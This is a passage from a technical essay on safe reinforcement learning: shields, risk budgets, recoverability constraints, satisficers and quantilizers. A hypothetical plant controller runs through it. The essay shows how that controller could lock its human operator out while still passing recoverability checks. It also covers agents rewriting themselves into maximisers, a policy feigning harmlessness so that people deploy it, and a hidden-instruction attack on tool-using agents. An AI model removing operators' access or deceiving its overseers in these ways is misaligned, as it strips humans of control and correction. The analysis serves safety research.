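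The tank's game has 602 states. The resulting shield won't let the agent open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the valve, once opened, must stay open for three seconds, and 6 litres could flow in during that time while none flows out. A level of 94 litres breaks no rule in itself, but it would be too late to act once the tank was about to overflow.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if the opponent could then force a violation using moves that the model allows. For all the designer knows, the real tank might make those moves, so no later choice by the agent could remove the danger. Otherwise, the agent may follow "any policy as long as it is safe".

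Some shields replace an unsafe action with a safe one instead of giving the agent a list of safe actions. An agent trained behind such a shield may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, because its bad choices do no harm. The shield therefore has to stay on after training.

A designer can enforce recoverability in the same way, by labelling as unsafe every state with no way back to a home state. Under the strongest definition of recoverability, the unsafe states are those from which the operator could not force a return.

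A shield this strict wouldn't work at the plant, where some risk remains whatever the controller does. The game lets the opponent choose anything that could happen, so the opponent can always win, which leaves the winning region empty and the shield with no action to allow. The plant needs a shield that tolerates a small amount of risk.

### Shields with a risk allowance

One solution is to limit the risk of each action. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) define an action's risk as the probability of an eventual violation if the agent takes that action now and behaves as safely as possible from then on. Their shield allows the action if this risk is at or below a threshold. If other parties share the environment, the risk can be calculated as if they will act to make a violation as likely as possible.

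Small risks can still add up. Suppose the plant has ten periods to run and the threshold is 2% per action. Leaving access open for one period and locking the operator out for the other nine gives a risk of 1 − 0.99 × 0.999⁹, or about 1.9%, so the shield allows it. In the next period the calculated risk is slightly lower, and the shield allows open access again. A controller that leaves access open throughout passes every check, but its total risk is 9.6%.

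Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by giving the agent a single allowance for the whole run. Each state carries a number, which is the probability of disaster that the agent may still incur from there. When the agent acts, it also sets the allowance it will have in each state that might come next, under two rules:

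- The average of the new allowances, weighted by the probability of each state, must not exceed the current allowance.
- No allowance may be lower than the smallest risk attainable from that state.

With a threshold of 0.90, the plant's controller starts with an allowance of 10%. Each open period has a 1% chance of ruining the plant, in which case the allowance has to be 100%. If the plant survives, the controller can carry forward at most (0.10 − 0.01)/0.99, or about 9.1%. After ten open periods it has about 0.5% left, which is too little for an eleventh.

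Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy the agent learns under these rules keeps its total risk within the initial allowance. They also prove that the best such policy earns nearly as much reward as any policy that meets the threshold, if the shield has a good estimate of the smallest attainable risk and some policy is strictly safer than required. In their experiments, the shielded agent stayed within its limit throughout training, including in a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 states. It sometimes learned more slowly, for instance when the direct route crossed lava. The method requires an accurate model of everything that affects safety.

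An agent that maximises reward will take as much risk as the threshold allows if doing so increases its reward. A designer who sets δ at 0.90 should therefore expect recoverability close to 0.90 whenever the constraint is binding.

### Moldovan and Abbeel's planner

Moldovan and Abbeel's 2012 planner is the earliest detailed example of a task reward combined with a recoverability constraint. It searches for the exploration policy with the highest reward among those that are δ-safe, meaning that an agent recalled at a random moment can still return home with probability at least δ.

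They prove that the problem is NP-hard by turning a logic puzzle into a map. The puzzle is a list of conditions, each of the form "X or Y or Z", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies them all. The route home on the map has one stage per condition, and the agent can get through a stage only if at least one of that condition's three variables is true. The agent doesn't know which variables are true, so it has a chance of getting home exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and nobody has an efficient method for deciding that for all such puzzles.

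Moldovan and Abbeel get around this by replacing the many possible maps with one average map. They subtract a penalty wherever the possible maps disagree about what an action will do, which guarantees that the planner never overestimates the chance of a return. This also lets them split the problem in two:

1. Find the return policy with the best chance of reaching home from each state s, and call the resulting cautious estimate v(s).
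2. Find the exploration policy that earns the most reward, subject to the condition on v below.

(1 − γ) × average of Σₜ γᵗ v(sₜ) − penalty ≥ δ

The factor (1 − γ)γᵗ is the probability that the recall comes at step t, so the formula averages the chance of a return over all possible recall times. Choosing the return policy first doesn't harm exploration, because a better return policy only makes the condition easier to meet.

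They tested the planner in a simulation of a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater that it couldn't leave. The table gives the reduction in uncertainty about the terrain's height after 15,000 steps, measured as entropy:

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
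| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

Loosening the constraint let the rover learn more, but removing it gave the worst result, because the rover soon got stuck in a crater. The constraint helped because it made up for an error in the standard exploration method, which assumes that an agent can always get back from wherever it goes. A perfect planner would do at least as well without a constraint.

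The planner is a constrained maximiser, but two of its parts favour safety for its own sake. The return policy maximises the probability of getting home, so at the plant it would lock the operator out as soon as a recall came. The best exploration policy often chooses at random between several actions, which made the rover wander, so Moldovan and Abbeel had it take the safest of those actions instead. If the plant's controller randomised between open access and a lockout, the same fix would make it always choose the lockout. Barrington's absolutist agent, which breaks ties in favour of the smaller risk, has the same weakness.

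### Later work on safe return

The 2012 planner has to solve a large optimisation problem at every step. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, reduced the cost by treating safety and the possibility of return separately. Their agent knows how it moves but doesn't know which places are safe. It begins in a small safe area and adds a new state only if three things hold:

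- Measurements taken nearby imply that the state is safe.
- The agent can reach it in one step from the area it has already approved.
- The agent can get back to that area through safe states.

Each enlarged area has a way back to the one before it, so the agent can always retrace its path to where it started.

Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, keep these conditions and add a task. Their agent explores until it is certain enough about the safety of its approved area, then maximises reward without leaving it. They also use a statistical method that needs less computation, and the amount per measurement stays constant as data accumulates. On grids and real Martian terrain data, their approach found nearly three times as many safe states as an earlier method, with no safety violations.

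Both methods assume that the outcome of each move is certain. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends the return condition to moves with uncertain outcomes. The agent may make a move that could take it off its planned route, as long as every place it could end up has a safe path back.

*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) tested a shield that takes over when the agent's estimated chance of getting back falls too low. In one task, the agent had to steer past a trap whose pull was stronger than the agent's own force. With a fairly small trap, unshielded agents got stuck in 63% of runs and shielded agents in none. With a trap three times the size, the figures were 89% and 88%. An ideal shield with perfect knowledge kept the agent out of traps of every size, but with the largest ones the agent never reached its goal.

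In another task, a robot arm had to stop a cube already sliding towards the edge of a table. The arm couldn't reach around the cube, so at the hardest setting the cube fell in about 95% of runs with or without a shield, and even perfect knowledge made no difference. The shield still predicted the falls accurately. Shaik and Venkataraman conclude that a shield can prevent a failure only if the robot controls whether it enters the hazard, and that otherwise its main use is to call a human for help. If the hazard is a person's mistake, having that control could mean controlling the person.

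### Counting what the constraint leaves

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that shields need not make agents less effective, despite their reputation for doing so. The paper's ideal filter leaves every safe action alone and replaces every unsafe one with a safe one. An action is safe if the agent can guarantee that it will avoid failure forever afterwards. An agent that learns to maximise reward behind this filter eventually earns as much as the best safe policy.

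The filter leaves every safe policy unchanged and makes the agent's behaviour safe whatever policy it tries. The agent is therefore choosing from exactly the set of safe policies, including the best one. Oh and colleagues recommend using the most permissive filter available.

This is useful for a robot that has to avoid walls. In the plant, however, if taking control from the operator is recoverable and earns more reward than any other option, an ideal recoverability filter allows the controller to do it and does nothing to discourage it.

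Suppose the controller can bring about any one of eight outcomes with certainty. Six require control over the operator, and two do not. A task ranks the outcomes, and the controller chooses the top one. Each outcome comes top in an equal share of all possible rankings, so the controller gains control under 6/8 of them, in line with the three-to-one ratio from Theorem 3.6. The constraint can change this share by removing some outcomes, and the same reasoning then applies to the rest.

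The last column of the table gives the average reward of the best remaining outcome when each outcome's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1:

| Outcomes the constraint removes | Share of rankings under which the controller gains control | Average best reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6/8 = 75% | 0.89 |
| Three that need control | 3/5 = 60% | 0.83 |
| Five that need control | 1/3 = 33% | 0.75 |
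| All six that need control | 0 | 0.67 |
| One that needs no control | 6/7 = 86% | 0.88 |
| One that needs no control and three that do | 3/4 = 75% | 0.80 |

Removing half of the outcomes that need control lowers the share only from 75% to 60%. Even when five of the six are gone, the controller still gains control for a third of the rankings. If the constraint instead removes one of the two outcomes that need no control, the share rises. The share falls only if the constraint removes a larger fraction of the outcomes that need control than of those that don't.

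A recoverability constraint isn't designed to do that, because it sorts outcomes by whether there is a way back. AG EF home, which a reversible lockout can satisfy, might allow all six outcomes. If the constraint instead requires that the operator can always force a return, it could rule out all six.

The count has the limits that Thorstad pointed out, and owners could avoid the pressure by asking only for the two outcomes that need no control. But they might not settle for those two, partly because the best of all eight outcomes is worth 0.89 on average, while the best of the two is worth 0.67 (last column). A constraint strict enough to remove the pressure can therefore also make the controller noticeably less useful.

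### Reversibility classes for tool calls

Language-model agents act mainly through tool calls, such as editing a file, sending an email or changing a database. In November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi proposed sorting these calls into five classes by whether anyone can undo them. R0 covers calls that only read information. R1 covers changes that the acting party can reverse exactly, and R2 covers changes it can reverse except for a small difference that it accepts. R3 includes destructive changes that stay within a closed system. R4 covers anything that reveals information to outsiders and any call the classifier doesn't recognise.

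By default, the system asks a person to approve calls in classes R2 to R4. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools. Of these, 62% fell into R0 and 21% into R4, and about a third would need approval by default. A designer can move some calls down to R1 by saving the state before the call, as long as the system confirms that the copy exists.

They replayed 2,158 recorded runs of agents working on test tasks, some of them under attack. In 29 runs they could link a successful attack to a particular action, and their system would have asked for approval of that action every time. A simpler rule that required approval for every action except reading would have caught 18. The system caught the other 11 because it treated web pages as a way to leak data. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the system would have asked for approval about 1.6 times per run, almost exactly as often as the simpler rule.

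The classes are uncertain. A human reviewer, working with AI suggestions, rated 148 of the tools and agreed with the original class for only 75. When the reviewer disagreed, it was usually to put the tool in a higher class. The list put saving a change in the version-control program Git in R1, but tests showed that if the user was in the middle of merging two versions, the standard way of undoing the save didn't bring back the unfinished merge.

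For the plant, the bigger gap is that a reversible action can still take control away from someone. If an agent removed a colleague's access but could restore it at will, and nobody outside had noticed or acted on the change, the removal could meet the conditions for R1, and the system wouldn't ask for approval. Waghmare and Sufi state that reversibility doesn't replace limits on an agent's authority. A rule against removing people's access would have to come from those limits.

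### Runtime certificates and the safe stop

In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) build a shield that guarantees a limit on the probability that an agent causes irreversible harm before its task ends, whichever language model runs the agent.

An agent's full transcript is too complicated to analyse, so the shield tracks a short list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent can write files or is in a protected folder. It learns from logs how tool calls change these facts. Then it calculates the worst that any agent could do with the permitted calls, assuming the least favourable probabilities that the logs don't rule out. If the logs contain no record of a call in some situation, the shield assumes that any outcome the designer listed as possible could follow. When the worst-case risk is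 too high, the shield forbids calls one at a time until the risk is within the limit, starting with those that add a lot of risk and matter little to the task.

In one test, the shield had to keep the risk below 10%. It certified a worst-case risk of 7.2%, while the true risk was 0.9%. In another test, Baheri and Wei ran a scripted agent and three small language models, two settings each, on a file system where some runs contained a hidden instruction to delete logs and email them out. Without the shield, between zero and 84.7% of runs ended in harm, depending on the agent. None of the 1,050 runs with the shield ended in harm.

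The shield didn't always make the agents less useful. The largest model completed 55.3% of its tasks with or without it. A smaller one improved from 3.3% to 38.7% because the shield blocked a step the model kept taking too early, and the model then went back to get the confirmation it had skipped.

The guarantee covers every agent that stays within the permitted calls, including one that is trying to cause harm, so it doesn't depend on the goals the model learned in training. This addresses part of the worry about instructed limits. But the guarantee covers only the harms on the designer's list, and it holds only if the tracked facts include everything that affects what happens next. Baheri and Wei can test this second condition on the logs but can't prove it.

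The guarantee also depends on a safe stop action, HALT, which hands control to a human and ends the task. Baheri and Wei assume that HALT always works from any state where the harm hasn't already happened, and that it always counts as safe. A shield that permits only HALT therefore gets no work done but has zero risk, so at least one shield can meet any risk limit, however strict.

An agent with no safe way to stop can reach a point where every action is too risky. The shield from Pranger and Könighofer then allows only the least risky actions. This is sensible for a robot, but it turns the constraint back into an objective. If the plant's limit were 0.05% per period, open access, with a risk of 1%, and a lockout, with a risk of 0.1%, would both exceed it, and the shield would allow the lockout because its risk is lower.

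With a safe stop, the task ends at HALT, so anything that goes wrong while the human is in charge doesn't count against the agent. The plant's controller could then always meet its constraint by handing over to the operator, and the constraint could never force it to lock the operator out. This is close to the instruction that the controller must not itself make the plant impossible to restore, and it has the same drawback: the operator may still ruin the plant. The handover counts as safe only because the calculation stops there. Stopping could itself cause the harm if, for example, a database were halfway through a conversion.

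The safe stop, HALT, is always permitted, but it leaves the task unfinished, so a reward-maximising agent will prefer any permitted action that earns more. In the tests with language models, the system imposed HALT when a model proposed forbidden calls four times in a row. The agent can have HALT as an option even if the operator has no way to stop it.

A designer can protect that ability by adding its loss to the list of harms. The shield's method requires harm to be permanent, and a lockout that the controller can reverse isn't permanent. The designer can therefore define the harm as "the operator has lost access at some point", which stays true whatever happens later. The certificate then limits the probability of any lockout, including one the controller would have reversed a minute later.

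## Satisficing and other rules that stop short of the maximum

The plant's owners could leave the constraint as it is and ask the controller for enough product rather than as much as possible. The controller would then not need to take every small gain from a lockout. But many plans may be good enough, and it would still have to choose one.

### Drawing at random from the acceptable plans

A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected value reaches a threshold. In Turner and Tadepalli's definition, it chooses among those plans at random, with equal probability.

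Turner's example is a robot that can take a cherry, an apple or a banana. If the fruits are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, there are six possible orderings. The table compares the robot's chance of taking the cherry with its chance of taking one of the other two:

| Threshold | Orderings that favour the other two | Ties | Orderings that favour the cherry | Average chance of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
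| 8 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |

At a threshold of 8, only the best fruit passes, so the robot behaves like a maximiser and the count is two to one. At a threshold of 3, two fruits pass, so the robot never takes the cherry if it is the worthless fruit and otherwise takes it half the time. At a threshold of 0, the robot picks any fruit at random.

The last column doesn't change, because the rule treats all three fruits alike. The robot takes each of them a third of the time, on average over the orderings. Lowering the threshold changes how the tendency is spread across the orderings but doesn't reduce its average.

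This spreading can make things worse for the plant's operator. The controller described earlier has eight possible outcomes, six of which require control over the operator. A maximiser leaves the operator in charge for a quarter of the possible task rankings. A satisficer that accepts the top four outcomes always has at least two that require control among them, because only two of the eight don't. Its chance of taking control averages 75%, the same as the maximiser's, but is at least 50% for every task. The owners therefore can't rely on the satisficer to leave access open for any task.

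Jessica Taylor's quantilizer also draws at random. It starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each plan before the task is taken into account. It ranks the plans by expected utility and draws from the top fraction q of that distribution. This is meant to limit the damage from errors in the utility estimates, because the agent is unlikely to pick the one plan that an error has made look excellent.

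For the plant's eight outcomes, a quantilizer with a uniform base and q = 1/2 is the same as the satisficer that accepts the top four. Turner and Tadepalli prove that uniform quantilizers have the same n-to-1 tendency as maximisers. Turner conjectures that this extends to other base distributions if they give enough probability to the larger set of outcomes.

### Every rule based only on expected utility

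Turner claims more broadly that no clever scheme based on expected utility avoids the tendency. The claim rests on the theorem about rules that depend only on expected utilities. For example, a robot that accepts a fruit only if it is worth exactly 5 takes the cherry in two of the six orderings and another fruit in the other four. Tossing a coin to choose between two such rules doesn't help either, because the combination still depends only on expected utilities.

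The theorem requires the larger set to contain copies of the smaller one, so having more options isn't enough. Turner gives a counterexample, adapted here to the fruit. The robot can take the cherry for certain or enter one of two lucky dips. One dip gives an apple 70% of the time and a banana 30%, and the other reverses the odds.

Let the fruits be worth 10, 9 and 0 in some order. If the cherry is worth 10 or 9, a maximiser takes it, because the better dip is worth at most 7. It enters a dip only if the cherry is worth 0, so it takes the cherry in four of the six orderings, even though there are two dips and only one cherry option. Swapping the fruits cannot turn a certain cherry into a gamble. Similarly, a few reliable plans that leave the operator in charge could be optimal in more orderings than the many risky plans that a lockout opens up.

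### Aiming at a target value

Some researchers prefer to give the agent nothing to maximise. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) presents a planning algorithm that guarantees an agent will, on average, meet its targets for several quantities at once, provided the targets are feasible. The paper is part of SatisfIA, a project that Jobst Heitzig helped start to study agents that don't maximise.

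A simpler version of the algorithm handles a single target. The project's example is a household robot that shops for apples. If the robot reaches the market, it can buy one or two packs of three.

| First move | Result | Averages the robot can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | It always reaches the market | 3 to 6 apples |
| Take public transport | It reaches the market in time with probability 2/3 | 2 to 4 apples |
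| Stay at home | It buys nothing | 0 apples |

With a target of 2.5 apples, the robot proceeds as follows:

1. For each move, it finds the achievable average closest to 2.5. This is 3 for walking, 2.5 for public transport and 0 for staying at home.
2. It picks one move whose average is at or below the target and one whose average is at or above it, such as staying at home and walking.
3. It randomises between them so that the overall average is right. Walking with probability p gives 3p apples, so p must be 5/6.
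4. It carries the chosen average forward as its new target. If it walks, it now aims for 3 apples, so it buys one pack.

The robot could also have met the target by picking public transport, without choosing randomly between first moves. The target of 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so the robot aims for a quarter of the way from 3 to 6 when it reaches the market, which is 3.75. It therefore buys two packs with probability 1/4 and one pack otherwise. Since it reaches the market two-thirds of the time, it averages 2.5 apples.

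The project proves that this procedure always meets the target on average, provided that the world model is correct and the target is feasible. But it also warns that an agent can meet the target in a dangerous way. The apple robot could walk and buy as many apples as possible with probability 5/12, and stay at home otherwise. That averages 2.5 apples too:

| Plan | No apples | 3 apples | 6 apples |
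|---|---|---|---|
| Walk or stay at home, and buy one pack | 1/6 | 5/6 | 0 |
| Take public transport | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Buy the maximum or stay at home | 7/12 | 0 | 5/12 |

This is harmless with apples. The project's more worrying example is an agent whose task is to return the global mean temperature to its pre-industrial level. It could meet the target on average by randomising between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

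A designer could also set a target for recoverability, expressed as a probability of ending in an acceptable state. Leaving access open for ten periods gives a probability of about 0.904. If the target is exactly that probability, any lockout raises the probability above the target. A target of 0.95 requires the controller to lock the operator out some of the time, for example by doing so for all ten periods with probability 53% and leaving access open otherwise. Even the lower target protects the operator only because the controller in the model cannot damage the plant. If it could, it could lock the operator out and then take enough extra risks to bring the probability back down.

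### Heitzig's reply to Turner

SatisfIA's agents aim for a target expected value, so Turner's claim about schemes based on expected utility seems to cover them too. Heitzig disagrees, accepting that the argument applies to satisficers and quantilizers but suspecting that it tacitly assumes a uniform random choice among acceptable plans. SatisfIA's agents would instead choose by explicit safety criteria. Heitzig doesn't recommend random choice, partly because the unsafe ways to reach a goal may not be rare. Heitzig also reported not having seen a formal proof of Turner's broader claim.

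Turner and Tadepalli's proof requires only that the choice depend on expected utilities alone and that the options have the right symmetry. It doesn't assume a random draw, so Heitzig is mistaken about what the argument assumes.

Heitzig is right, though, that the theorem doesn't cover an agent with a separate safety criterion. Suppose the controller prefers, among the plans that meet its target, one that leaves the operator's access open. It can't identify such a plan from expected utilities alone. When the owners swap the values of two products, the products' utilities are swapped too, but the preference for open access doesn't change. Dima and colleagues present this freedom to apply safety criteria as an advantage of not maximising.

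The controller's behavior then depends on the criterion. In the earlier example, the constraint permits all eight outcomes, and the controller now accepts the top few in the owners' ranking. The table shows how often it takes control, averaged over all rankings, under three ways of choosing among the accepted outcomes. The last column assumes that outcomes requiring control have the higher chance of return, as a lockout does at the plant.

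| Outcomes accepted | Random choice | Avoid control if possible | Highest chance of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Top 2 | 75% | 54% | 96% |
| Top 4 | 75% | 21% | 100% |
| Top 6 | 75% | 4% | 100% |
| Top 7 | 75% | 0% | 100% |

Accepting more outcomes has no effect by itself, as the random column shows, but it gives the safety criterion more influence, which can help or harm the operator. Heitzig's reply therefore works for a criterion that protects the operator and fails badly for one that rewards only recoverability.

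SatisfIA's proposed criteria include how much a plan changes the environment, how novel the behaviour is, and how drastically the agent could alter the world. Heitzig considers measures of the agent's own power an important class of criteria. At the plant, such a measure could miss a reversible lockout, as POWER does, so the criterion would have to measure what the operator can still do.

A modest target can also be impossible to meet without conflicting with other people's goals. One critic of the project imagined an agent whose goal is only a few trillion paperclips, but whose safest plan is still to stop humanity from interfering. Heitzig replied that an AI system should reject such a task because of that conflict, and that a human jury might have to approve the plans of the most powerful systems. At the plant, the controller would refuse the 21% of tasks for which none of the top four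 outcomes leaves the operator in charge, and the owners would have to accept those refusals.

### Satisficers that become maximisers

Even a well-designed satisficer might not remain one. Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that a satisficer able to rewrite itself has an easy way to reach its threshold, which is to become a maximiser. A maximiser of some utility achieves at least as much of it, on average, as a satisficer in the same position. So if the satisficer has any strategy that would reach the threshold, it could turn itself into a maximiser instead, which may be simpler than carrying out a complicated strategy.

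A reader gave an example in which rewriting is the only way to succeed. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, but she gets 10 if she refuses.

If Sally wins the toss, she won't refuse 9 paperclips, because 9 meets her target. Before the toss, she therefore expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5 paperclips, which is below her target. A maximiser would refuse the 9 and take the 10, so it would expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9. Sally can reach her target by becoming a maximiser before the toss.

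If she chose a whole strategy in advance and kept to it, she would have no incentive to rewrite herself. But only the maximiser's strategy reaches her target, so she would still act like a maximiser. With a target of 8.5, both strategies would pass, and she would be free to choose either one, including the maximiser's.

Several readers objected that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to change. Armstrong replied that it has no reason to stay the same either, since both choices are satisfactory. The argument therefore shows less than its title suggests. If the threshold is within reach, maximising is always acceptable to a satisficer and is sometimes the only acceptable choice. Otherwise, the tie-breaking rule determines which acceptable choice it makes.

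A satisficer that can't rewrite itself might build a maximiser to help it, and the helper could carry on after the satisficer has what it needs. At the plant, a verifier would have to check the helper's later actions as part of the plan. If the check is accurate, the helper has to keep the plant recoverable, but it could still lock the operator out to make more product if the lockout passed the check.

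Some readers proposed capping the utility of each outcome instead, so that 9 paperclips are worth as much as 10 or 10 million. With a threshold on the average number of paperclips, an agent would accept even a gamble with one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, and the cap avoids this. But an agent with capped utility is still an ordinary maximiser, so it keeps trying to raise the probability of having at least 9 paperclips. The plant's controller behaves similarly when it is rewarded for a restorable plant.

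Armstrong later found agents that don't become maximisers of their original utility. In *not all non maximisers become maximisers* (2017), the agent must keep its expected utility between two bounds. A maximiser might exceed the upper bound, so becoming one is no longer automatically acceptable.

*Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017) gives an example with three actions, with utilities of 0, 5 and 10. One action, picked uniformly at random, becomes unavailable, and the agent chooses between the other two. The agent must decide in advance what to choose from each pair, and its expected utility must be between 4 and 6.

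| Policy | From 0 and 5 | From 5 and 10 | From 0 and 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise | 5 | 10 | 10 | 8.33 |
| Minimise | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1.67 |
| Choose in a circle | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The policy in the last row chooses 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0. No utility function can rank the actions this way, yet the policy meets the requirement. Armstrong shows that every consistent ranking of the three actions gives an average outside the bounds. Choosing at random from each pair also meets the requirement.

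Armstrong doesn't recommend such agents. They can meet their bounds by mixing an extreme policy with deliberate inefficiency, as in SatisfIA's climate example, and Armstrong concludes that the design "isn't really any better" than a satisficer. Such an agent may also prefer to remain ignorant if it can't adjust its policy before it receives some information, because what it learns could lead it to choices that push its average out of bounds. A plant controller of this kind might therefore have a reason not to inspect the plant.

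### Plans that the agent can find

Real agents also stop short of the maximum because they can't consider every plan. Turner argues that the tendency to seek power remains, but that one should count only the plans an agent knows how to carry out. If the known plans that gain power contain n copies of the known plans that don't, the theorem applies to that smaller set.

Limiting the number of plans the controller considers doesn't by itself reduce the pressure to seek power. Suppose the controller draws a few of the eight outcomes at random and takes the best of them. Since it is equally likely to consider any outcome, it still has a 75% chance, on average, of choosing one that needs control, whether it draws two or seven. Turner and Tadepalli prove the general version of this result.

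Limited search protects the operator only if plans for gaining control are harder to find than other plans. Suppose the search finds plans for both outcomes that leave the operator in charge, but for only one of the six that require control. An outcome that requires control then comes first in a third of the possible rankings. Once a better search finds plans for the other five, that share rises to three-quarters, even though the task and the selection rule are the same.

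Turner gives an extreme example of a hard-to-find outcome. An agent has a trillion possible actions. Two lead to chocolate, and the rest are split evenly between candy and a hug. If the agent tries 100 actions at random, its chance of finding the chocolate is about one in five billion, so increasing the reward for chocolate makes almost no difference to what it learns. With unlimited training, it would find the chocolate, and the usual count would apply again.

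Turner proposes testing this in simulation by training agents on many different rewards and seeing how readily their behaviour follows the reward. In *Minecraft*, for example, researchers could reward an agent for reaching a particular region of the map. Turner expects a weak learner to wander near the start wherever the reward is, and a stronger one to learn to travel, perhaps by taming a horse, because most regions are far away. If changing the reward doesn't redirect the agents, retargetable training isn't creating the pressure. Turner cautions that a trained policy could act as if it were not retargetable so that people would be more willing to deploy it.

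### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

Turner's suggestions for escaping the tendency include a decision rule biased towards outcomes that need no power. One such rule is imitation. If the controller learns to copy skilled staff who always left the operator's access open, it will probably do the same. Its owners can't redirect it by assigning new values to the products, because it doesn't choose by those values.

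A fixed default, such as leaving access open, works similarly if it passes the check. Both methods can greatly reduce usefulness. An imitator may not know how to make a product that the staff never made, and Turner observes that even a perfect imitator may be unable to do a backflip if its teacher can't.

A quantilizer with a base distribution of human plans is a compromise. It chooses the more useful plans from among those that people might have followed. If a fraction p of the base involves a lockout, then drawing from the top fraction q can raise the chance of a lockout to at most p/q. Suppose one in 1,000 human plans locks the operator out:

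| Share of plans the quantilizer draws from | Highest possible chance of a lockout |
|---|---|
| All | 0.1% |
| Top 10% | 1% |
| Top 1% | 10% |
| Top 0.1% | 100% |

To get more useful plans, the owners therefore have to draw from a smaller share, which weakens the safety guarantee in proportion.

Turner notes that owners could also lose the protection by rejecting useless plans. A base distribution can look very safe only because most of its plans achieve nothing. Suppose 990 of 1,000 ordinary plans do nothing towards a new product, 4 make it with the operator's approval and 6 make it through a lockout. A single random draw leads to a lockout 0.6% of the time, but if the owners keep drawing until they get the product, the figure is 60%.

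A recoverability check can filter the plans in the same way. Suppose 999 of 1,000 ordinary plans leave access open throughout, and one locks the operator out for one period. Every plan passes the check over ten periods. Over eleven, the 999 open plans fail, and the plan with the lockout passes with a score of 0.903. A controller that draws only from the permitted plans will then lock the operator out every time, even though it maximises nothing and copies people who almost never did so.

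## When the constraint can be kept only by controlling other people

With eleven periods to run, leaving access open throughout fails the check at 0.90, so every policy that passes includes some chance of a lockout. The lockout now comes from the constraint itself rather than from the task or the selection rule, so even a controller with no objective must sometimes lock the operator out.

### How the horizon decides who has access

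The operator is exactly as careful in the eleventh period as in the first ten. Only the number of periods that the verifier counts has changed. The last column of the table gives the smallest number of locked periods with which a fixed schedule can pass:

| Periods | Always open | Always locked | Locked periods needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.990 | 0 |
| 11 | 0.895 | 0.989 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.818 | 0.980 | 11 |
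| 50 | 0.605 | 0.951 | 44 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.905 | 100 |
| 105 | 0.348 | 0.900 | 105 |
| 106 | 0.345 | 0.899 | No schedule passes |

The longer the run, the fewer periods the operator can leave open, because locked periods also carry some risk and use up part of the 10% allowance. The operator can leave nine periods open in a run of 20 but none in a run of 100.

A random horizon has the same effect. In Moldovan and Abbeel's definition, somebody recalls the agent at a random moment, after an average wait set by the discount factor γ. If we ignore any risk during the return itself, the probability that the plant is still restorable at the recall under open access is (1 − γ)/(1 − 0.99γ). This is at least 0.90 only if γ is about 0.917 or lower, an average wait of at most about 11 periods. Moldovan and Abbeel used a γ of 0.99 for their grid worlds and 0.999 for the Mars rover. At the plant, a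 γ of 0.99 gives a probability of 0.50 under open access and 0.91 under a permanent lockout, while a γ of 0.999 gives only 0.50 even under the lockout. A designer who picks γ to suit the task may therefore also decide, without noticing, whether the operator keeps access.

The verifier could instead check only the next ten periods, and repeat this every period. Open access then passes every check while the total risk builds up, as it does with a shield that limits the risk of each action separately. The operator keeps access indefinitely, but the chance that the plant is still restorable after 100 periods is only 37%.

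### The price of a binding constraint

A constraint that excludes the policy the controller would otherwise choose lowers the value it can achieve on its objective, and this loss can be calculated. Suppose a run lasts 20 periods and the owners prefer to have the operator involved. The task reward is 10 if access stays open throughout and 8 if the operator is locked out throughout.

Open access earns more but fails the check, with a return probability of 0.818. A lockout passes easily, with 0.980. The best permitted policy draws lots between them at the start. If it chooses the lockout with probability p, the plant stays restorable with probability 0.818 + 0.162p, which reaches 0.90 when p is about 0.51. The average reward is then 8.99. (A schedule with 11 locked periods would also pass. But if each locked period costs 0.1 in reward, that schedule earns 8.9, slightly less than the lottery.)

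A Lagrange multiplier, written λ, turns this problem into ordinary maximisation by putting a price on return probability. The controller then maximises

task reward + λ × (ρ − δ)

where ρ is the return probability and δ the threshold. The preferred policy depends on the price:

| λ | Open access | Lockout | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | Open access |
| 5 | 9.59 | 8.40 | Open access |
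| 12.3 | 8.99 | 8.99 | Tie |
| 20 | 8.36 | 9.60 | Lockout |

The correct Lagrange multiplier is the one at which the two policies score equally, since only then can a random choice between them be among the best policies. It equals the difference in reward divided by the difference in return probability, or 2/0.162, which is about 12.3. *Towards Painless Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs* (2022) derives a general upper limit on this multiplier. The limit is the reward lost by switching from the best permitted policy to the safest one, divided by the margin by which the safest one satisfies the constraint. Here that is 0.99/0.080, which is also about 12.3.

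Over ten periods the price is zero. Open access passes with 0.004 to spare, so the controller takes the higher reward and the constraint doesn't affect its choice. This is an instance of complementary slackness, the rule that at the best permitted policy

λ × (ρ − δ) = 0

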